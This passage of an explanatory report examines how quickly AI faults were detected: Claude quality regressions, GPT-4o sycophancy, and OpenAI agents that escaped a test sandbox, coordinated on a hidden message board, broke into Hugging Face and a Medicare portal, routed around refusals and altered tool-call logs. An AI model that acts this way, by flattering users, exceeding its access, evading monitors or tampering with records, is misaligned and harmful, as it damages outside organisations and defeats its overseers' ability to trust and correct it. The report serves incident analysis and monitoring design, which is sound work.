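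It is only partly clear which of the 2025 remedies were in place by then. Anthropic says it could immediately confirm that its API and the systems that run the models were unaffected. That is a clear improvement on 2025, and the newer evaluations may explain it, although the company doesn't say so. But its evaluations did not at first reproduce the faults in Claude Code. The remedies seem to have worked best on the servers, where the 2025 faults were. An evaluation that always starts a new session can't find a bug in sessions that someone resumes after an hour.

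Staff could also examine individual complaints. Cherny, writing as bcherny, told one user that he had read all five transcripts the user had submitted and checked the effort setting in the company's records. His reply shows that staff had some access to reported conversations, but not whether the tools promised in 2025 had made that access faster.

Anthropic has now promised that more of its staff will use the public version of Claude Code, that it will run broad evaluations on each model for every change to the system prompt, and that it will gradually release any change that might reduce intelligence. A gradual release is especially useful for detection because users who have the change can be compared with users who don't yet have it.

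### GPT-4o in April 2025

OpenAI withdrew a faulty update much faster. On 24 April 2025, it began releasing a new version of GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* repeats an example from Bloomberg in which a user pretended to have an eating disorder and ChatGPT responded by praising hunger. Researchers call this kind of excessive agreement *sycophancy*.

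OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes three sources of evidence from before the release:

- **Offline tests** generally looked good, but none of the tests that OpenAI used to approve releases tracked sycophancy.
- **User ratings** were favourable. In a trial with a small number of users, people seemed to like the new version.
- **Expert testers** were less comfortable. Some felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, though sycophancy was not an explicit part of their testing and several were more concerned about tone and style.

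OpenAI went with the ratings and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

The ratings were weak evidence because OpenAI had also trained the model on users' approval. The update added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the signals that rewarded the model during training. A model that has learned to win approval will tend to do well in a test of approval, whether or not its answers are better. OpenAI believes its changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company likewise blamed too much attention to short-term feedback.

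OpenAI doesn't say how often testers have felt uneasy about updates that turned out to be fine, so the testers' false alarm rate is unknown.

OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April and monitored usage and feedback for two days. By Sunday the problem was clear. The company changed the system prompt that night to reduce the harm and began restoring the old version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. It was probably able to act this quickly largely because the update reached ChatGPT's users in general, rather than a small share of requests, and a user could recognise flattery in a single reply. Even so, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, so a few days were enough to expose a great many of them.

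Afterwards, OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy to its release process and to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when the evidence is only qualitative and the ratings look good. It also planned to let volunteers try some updates early and to announce small updates as well as large ones. It had not announced this update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle. Announcements also help outsiders detect changes, because users can compare the announced date with when they first noticed a difference.

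### How long each fault lasted

The last column lists, for each fault, a signal that might have revealed it sooner. Except for the testers' doubts and the test scores at medium effort, nothing in the companies' accounts suggests that anyone looked at these signals before users complained.

| Fault | Began | Investigation | Fixed | Days from start to fix | Possible signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
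| GPT-4o: flattery | 24 April 2025 | Monitoring after release; clear by 27 April | About 29 April | 5 | Testers' doubts |
| Claude: wrong servers | 5 August 2025 | Late August | 4 to 18 September | 30 to 44 | Short prompts on servers for long ones |
| Claude: stray characters | 25 August 2025 | Late August | 28 August to 2 September | 3 to 8 | Foreign characters in replies to English prompts |
| Claude: lost tokens | 25 or 26 August 2025 | Late August | 4 to 12 September | 9 to 18 | No simple one |
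| Claude Code: lower effort | 4 March 2026 | Early March | 7 April | 34 | Slightly lower test scores |
| Claude Code: deleted reasoning | 26 March 2026 | Already under way | 10 April | 15 | Cache misses in resumed sessions |
| Claude Code: length limit | 16 April 2026 | Already under way | 20 April | 4 | Broader evaluations |

A faster alarm would have shortened some incidents only slightly. Anthropic began looking into complaints about Claude Code within weeks, perhaps days, of lowering the effort setting, but didn't reverse the change until April. It spent most of that time diagnosing the problem and deciding what users wanted. The length limit lasted only four days, probably because investigators were already running broader tests when it took effect.

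### User complaints as the first alarm

Complaints led to both of Anthropic's investigations, and OpenAI relied partly on user feedback to recognise its mistake. Users are often the first to notice a drop in quality because they know what they wanted from an answer, which token counts and error codes don't record.

The number of complaints is a poor measure, however, because it also depends on the number of users. Clubic's *AMD tire à vue sur Anthropic* reports that Claude's daily users rose from 4 million in January 2026 to 11.3 million in early March. If 100 people a day had complained in January, about 280 would have done so in March even if quality had not changed. Complaints per active user would be a better signal, just as the share of patients with an alert was a better signal in the sepsis study.

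Users' expectations change as well. One participant in the Hacker News discussion found he was swearing at Claude about twice as often per message as in the previous three weeks, and concluded that either the model or his patience had degraded.

When users complained that OpenAI's coding assistant Codex was getting worse, the Codex team investigated and found no large fault that would explain a steady decline. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) attributes the complaints to several smaller faults and to shifts in behaviour over time. Willison observed in 2025 that complaints about degraded models often turn out to be unfounded, but in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (Willison, 2026) he noted that two months of complaints about Claude Code had been justified. An operator that dismisses complaints because earlier ones were unfounded will miss cases like this.

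Details make a complaint much more useful. Anthropic credits the people who submitted feedback from within Claude Code or posted specific examples that others could reproduce. In 2025 it lacked a clear way to connect complaints with its recent changes. An operator can make this easier by recording the time, model version and server for each complaint, alongside a list of every change. The invoice company's accounts department could note the invoice number whenever a total looks wrong, and the company could then check whether the errors began on one date.

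This works only if someone reads the output. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* quotes a user who pointed out that in an automated pipeline, a drop in quality can stay hidden until several tasks later. The invoice company would have the same problem if it paid invoices without anyone checking the totals, and the first complaint might come from a supplier.

### What the companies' reports leave out

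Only the companies could have supplied much of this evidence, such as the fact that 0.8% of requests were going to the wrong servers, or that a bug was deleting reasoning from resumed sessions. The companies also admit to embarrassing mistakes, which makes those parts of their accounts more credible.

The reports are less reliable as complete explanations. Laurenzo dated the decline in Claude Code to February, before the first change that Anthropic lists. Cherny said in April that the model had been setting the length of its own reasoning since 9 February. In his reply about the five transcripts, he added that the turns with made-up content had no reasoning at all, even with effort set to high, and that the company was investigating. Anthropic's incident report doesn't discuss this possible cause.

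The reports also don't show how much worse the answers became. Anthropic's only figure for Claude Code is the 3% drop on one evaluation. In *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline*, Nolan (2026) reports that Dave Kennedy, who runs the security company TrustedSec, said his team had measured a 47% fall in the quality of Claude's code. The two figures measure different things, and neither comes with enough detail for an outsider to check it.

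Motives are even harder to verify. Many users suspected that Anthropic had reduced quality to save computing power. The company denies that it degrades its models on purpose, though it told Nolan that demand had stretched its infrastructure. Outsiders who monitor endpoints could find independent evidence that a model had changed, but they would not detect a new default setting in Claude Code.

The largest omission from these case reports is incidents that nobody noticed or that a company chose not to describe. Anthropic wrote in its 2025 account that it doesn't usually share so much technical detail. It mentioned that its TPU servers sometimes dropped the most likely token in December 2024, but only because that fault helped to explain a later one. Faults that users can't see are particularly unlikely to lead to a public report.

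This selection also makes detection look faster than it is, because the faults that nobody finds don't count towards the average delay.

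## Case reports: agents that acted outside their task

In the summer of 2026, agents that OpenAI was training or testing broke into other organisations' systems. OpenAI's logs were much more detailed than those of the invoice company or an outside auditor, and included the agents' tool calls and written reasoning. OpenAI still took nine days to connect its agents with one break-in and about eight weeks to discover another.

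An alarm can be late because the necessary record is missing, because nobody reads the record, or because someone reads it and decides that it doesn't matter. An organisation may also know that something happened but not who did it. More logging mainly helps when records are missing.

### Warnings before the Hugging Face break-in

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well models can exploit software flaws, in an environment that was supposed to isolate them from the internet and from each other. They were not serving customers, and OpenAI ran them without many of the safeguards in its products. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release.

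The table follows OpenAI's technical report on the incident, published that August.

| Date | What came to light | Response |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | A team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and saw forbidden internet access | None described |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flagged scanning inside the research network | Responders traced it to ExploitGym and the message board; on-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
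| 5 July | An alert followed the failure of a shared server, where agents had gained administrator access | OpenAI took the server offline and tightened controls; tests resumed on 7 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced a break-in | OpenAI asked the next day, as a customer, whether its own data were affected |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool flagged unusual account activity inside OpenAI | Responders began stopping the runs five and a half hours later |
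| 20 July | Stolen credentials matched those in Hugging Face's investigation | OpenAI informed Hugging Face and blocked the test |

The alerts on 27 June and 5 July came 14 and 6 days before the break-in, so a faster detector would have made little difference. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes the problem as warning signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on.

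According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board in early July, or how significant it was. But the responders to the June alert had already connected the scanning with the board.

The decision to let the June run continue is harder to judge. ExploitGym asks agents to attack software, so scanning a network may have looked normal for this test, and OpenAI doesn't say how many similar alerts had been harmless. A norm based on intent would have given a clearer answer, because messages between agents in separate runs broke a rule, however much hacking the test involved.

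The number of files agents wrote to the shared server might also have provided a rare-firing signal. Agents were meant to download software from the server, and the first file an agent is known to have written there dates from 20 April, 82 days before the break-in. A useful count would have to exclude files that downloads can leave in a cache. As with the signals for degraded chatbots, this one is much easier to pick in hindsight.

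### Why attribution took four more days

The agents' attacks on OpenAI's own systems, which came after the break-in at Hugging Face, set off the alert on 19 July. OpenAI's report describes no alert during the break-in itself, although the agents' transcripts recorded it. Until then, the company had mainly monitored the written reasoning of agents that its staff used for coding, rather than agents in research runs.

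Hugging Face discovered the break-in independently. When OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, they contacted the company, which had already replaced two of those credentials. Hugging Face also reported that its investigation had turned up the name of an OpenAI server. Neither company could fully interpret its own evidence without the other's.

If they had compared server names when OpenAI first got in touch on 17 July, they might have made the connection three days sooner. That would have been too late to protect Hugging Face, but it might have prevented the attack on OpenAI's own systems two days later.

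### What investigators could read

OpenAI invited three researchers from the model evaluation group METR and the AI safety group Redwood Research to examine the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the board, and that about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

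They had about 1.2 million entries from the message board and 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. But even these records had gaps:

- The transcripts gave approximate start and end times for each run, but no times for individual actions. The investigators had to reconstruct these.
- Most transcripts lacked a small part of the agent's activity.
- About 7% contained tool calls that agents had altered, so that the record differed from what had actually happened. The alterations that the investigators found were small, obvious tests, but they could not rule out subtler ones.

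OpenAI reports that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its monitors read. The two accounts may refer to different logs. Either way, a detector that relies on tool calls needs a copy of them that the agent can't change.

To estimate how much was missing, Wijk and colleagues drew 100 messages at random and looked for the action that had written each one. They concluded that they had just over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. Other operators could use the same method wherever two systems record the same event. The invoice company, for example, could check 100 payments from its bank statement against its agent's log.

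The records were harder to read than to collect. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and used about $400,000 worth of computing, mostly on having GPT-5.6 Sol analyse the records. The model produced well over a thousand pages of analysis and made errors that they didn't notice for some time. It was also one of the two models involved in the break-in, and they could not rule out that it had misled them.

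The investigation didn't cover how OpenAI had handled the warnings. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked for an analysis of only the events between 7 and 13 July, which leaves out the alerts of 27 June and 5 July. As a result, only OpenAI has explained why those alerts didn't stop the tests.

### Replaying the break-in through a new monitor

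OpenAI has since extended its monitoring to research runs. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, the system first looks for patterns in the model's internal activity. Other models then examine the monitored model's reasoning and tool calls, and an agent reads the full transcript if necessary. When OpenAI replayed the July records, this system raised an alarm about 30 minutes after the agents escaped the test environment and more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face.

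The 30-minute detection delay depends on which escape it is measured from. In OpenAI's chronology, agents reached the internet just after midnight on 8 July, more than three days before the break-in. The replay seems to start from a later escape, probably the one on the night of 9 July. Measured from 8 July, the delay would be about two days, though the lead time would be the same.

The replay also favours the system, because OpenAI expanded it in response to this incident. Neither account gives a false alarm rate. An incident in September is better evidence, since the system was running live. It flagged a model's unauthorised internet access within 15 minutes, and a person began to review the alert three minutes later, while the training run was still under way. That is a great improvement on July, but it is a single case that the system is known to have caught.

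OpenAI now also expects staff to pause the activity that triggered a serious alert if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This rule would probably have stopped the run in June. But it also means that false alarms will interrupt legitimate work when staff can't resolve them in that time.

### The Medicare portal

On 18 June (early on 19 June in Canberra), an OpenAI agent researching public medical spending broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved some non-public files. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records.

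Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and text messages released to the Australian parliament to reconstruct what followed. The Hugging Face break-in had prompted a review of old runs, during which OpenAI's security team documented the incident by 12 August. On 10 September, the team emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address for security tips from the public. Staff checked that inbox once a day and opened the message almost 36 hours after it arrived. They confirmed the security flaw on 15 September. The prime minister's office heard about it nine days after the email.

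According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), OpenAI says its notice was late because it had intended to give agencies a detailed account once its investigation was complete. It now says it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. The Australian government also missed the break-in. In Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), Prime Minister Anthony Albanese says an investigation will examine why.

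The next table divides the delays in both cases by their main cause.

| Interval | Length | Main cause |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI staff see forbidden internet access, to Hugging Face break-in | 46 days | Warnings did not lead OpenAI to stop the tests for good |
| Start of Hugging Face break-in, to OpenAI's alert | 8 days | Unread records |
| Hugging Face's announcement, to link with OpenAI | 4 days | Slow attribution |
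| Medicare break-in, to OpenAI's internal record | Up to 55 days | Unread records |
| OpenAI's internal record, to email | At least 29 days | Late notice |
| Email, to first reading | 1.5 days | Unread message |

A better detector could have removed most of the 55 days before OpenAI documented the Medicare incident, but it could not have shortened the 29 days after that. Missing records caused none of these delays at OpenAI. That doesn't prove missing records are a minor problem in general, because a search of stored logs can't find a break-in they didn't record.

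### Searching the stored logs

The review that uncovered the Medicare incident examined "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", according to Information Age. Cross (2026), in *AI Agents Broke Boundaries, Costing OpenAI $500K Daily*, puts the material at 50 petabytes and the cost at $500,000 a day.

On 16 September, OpenAI disclosed six more incidents and introduced a new internal process for reporting safety problems (Fried and Sabin, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, 2026). By 23 October, it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times (*OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026). Unauthorised activity can be much less serious than a break-in, so this doesn't mean that the agents broke into 100 organisations.

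Billions of runs are too many to study as closely as Wijk and colleagues studied their 1,300. They spent roughly $300 per transcript, so at that rate a billion runs would cost $300 billion. Most runs are probably far shorter, but even at 10 cents each the total would be $100 million. A search on this scale has to filter the runs first, and it will miss any behaviour the filter does not cover. OpenAI says hindsight has improved its ability to find the kinds of behaviour involved in the Hugging Face incident, so its review is likely to be better at finding repeats of that behaviour than at finding something new.

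Reading a random sample of the runs the filter didn't flag would give some idea of what it misses. If reviewers read 3,000 of them closely and found no incidents, the rule of three would put the share of unflagged runs that contain an incident below 0.1%. In a billion such runs, that could still be a million incidents.

Some activity may also never have been recorded. METR and Redwood reported on 22 October that a pilot review earlier in the year had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, as The Straits Times also reports. Agents could have used one of these weaknesses to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified this. Outsiders can find some activity without the company's logs, as Transluce did in public web records, but only where another service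 kept a copy.

### An agent that is refused and tries another route

Australian ministers' descriptions of the Medicare incident suggest a simple signal that operators could look for, which is any run where a tool or website refuses access and the agent then tries something else. In Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, Albanese says the portal's blocks were telling the agent "no" and that it found a way around them. Checking for this requires only the result code of each call and the name of the tool or site.

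Agents routinely work around obstacles in ordinary tasks. If an article is behind a paywall, an agent looks for the same facts elsewhere, and if a folder is read-only, it saves the file in another one. Users want this persistence, and OpenAI acknowledges that finding shortcuts can be desirable, which makes it hard to draw a boundary during training between acceptable and unacceptable workarounds. OpenAI's report gives no figure for how often agents in ordinary use are blocked and try another route.

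Suppose it happens in 5% of normal runs, and one run in 10,000 is anomalous. Even if every anomalous run contained the pattern, only about one alarm in 500 would be real. The operator could make the signal more specific by adding conditions:

1. The refusal means that the agent lacks permission, rather than that the page is missing or the server is busy.
2. The next attempt seeks the same protected information.
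3. The attempt uses a login or method of access that the task did not provide.

If the pattern with these conditions matched only 0.05% of normal runs and still matched half of the anomalous ones, about one alarm in 11 would be real, which is reasonable if a person or another model then checks the alarms. But the last two conditions require the content of the calls and some knowledge of the task, so metadata would no longer be enough. The operator should also measure how often the pattern matches its own normal runs, since a research agent will encounter many more refusals than one that reads invoices.

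The operator of an agent has a considerable advantage over the owner of a website because it can record the agent's actions across sites. According to the released documents, the Medicare agent had first tried and failed to obtain non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. OpenAI's record of the run contained the whole sequence. Neither organisation's own website logs would, so the failed attempt would be easy to dismiss from the institute's logs alone. In September, Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles described the agent's interactions with the institute and two other bodies as "entirely normal", because it had accessed only public information there.

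Even a specific version of the signal may come too late, because the attempt that triggers it could be the break-in itself. The difficulty of the task might provide an earlier warning. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as one that a model had solved. OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to join the board when they were allowed to reason for longer.

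An operator who can read only some transcripts could therefore start with long runs on tasks that no agent has completed. ExploitGym's creators had already warned that some tasks might be impossible. In ordinary use, nobody has a list of uncompleted tasks. A long run without progress is only a rough substitute, because many such runs will come from agents that are simply stuck.

### What the incident ledger measures

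Manifold Security, which sells security for AI systems, has compiled a ledger of publicly reported incidents in which agents took harmful actions their operators did not intend. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* reports that, as of 30 October, the ledger contained 59 incidents that took place between July 2025 and September 2026. The median time from an agent's first action to public disclosure was 70 days. Manifold benefits commercially if such incidents seem common and badly handled, so its criteria for including them matter.

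The 70 days measure the time to public disclosure, not to detection. The Medicare incident became public on 24 September, 98 days after the break-in, but OpenAI had known about it for at least 43 of those days. The figure also depends on which action counts as the first. OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face incident ten days after the break-in began, but 92 days after an agent wrote the first known file to the shared server.

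The ledger's dates also introduce a bias. An incident from 1 September could appear in it by 30 October only if disclosure took less than 60 days. Slower disclosures from late summer are still missing, which lowers the median disclosure time, but OpenAI's search of old logs has revealed many old incidents, which raises it. Several of these were disclosed together, so they are not independent examples of how quickly companies report.

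Companies gave a full explanation of the root cause for only 24% of the incidents in the ledger, and the exact model and version for only 12%. A customer reading about the other 88% can't easily tell whether it is running the same model.

Hal Lonas, chief technology officer of the identity-verification company Trulioo, told IT Brew that 70 days was too long, but that the right delay depends partly on how long the flaw takes to fix. Publishing a flaw too early can help attackers. This is a reason to delay a public announcement, but not a private warning to the affected organisation, which may be the only one able to fix the flaw.

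### Records that would have helped

Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) reports that a coalition of more than 120 organisations, including Nvidia, Cisco and CrowdStrike, is developing a framework called the Shared AI Findings Exchange. Participants would have to disclose certain incidents involving agents and preserve detailed records of what went wrong.

The two OpenAI cases suggest some specific logging practices. Recording the time of every action would have saved Wijk and colleagues from reconstructing when the actions happened. Storing logs where agents can't alter them would have removed their doubts about tampering. Long retention did help, because under a thirty-day limit the records of the Medicare run would have been deleted before the start of the review that found it.

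A list of the outside sites each run contacted would probably have been the easiest way to help with attribution. On 17 July, OpenAI could have searched it for Hugging Face without reading any agent's reasoning. Some of the traffic passed through other companies' services, so a list compiled at the edge of OpenAI's network would have been incomplete. A list compiled from the agents' tool calls would have covered more, provided the agents had not altered those calls.
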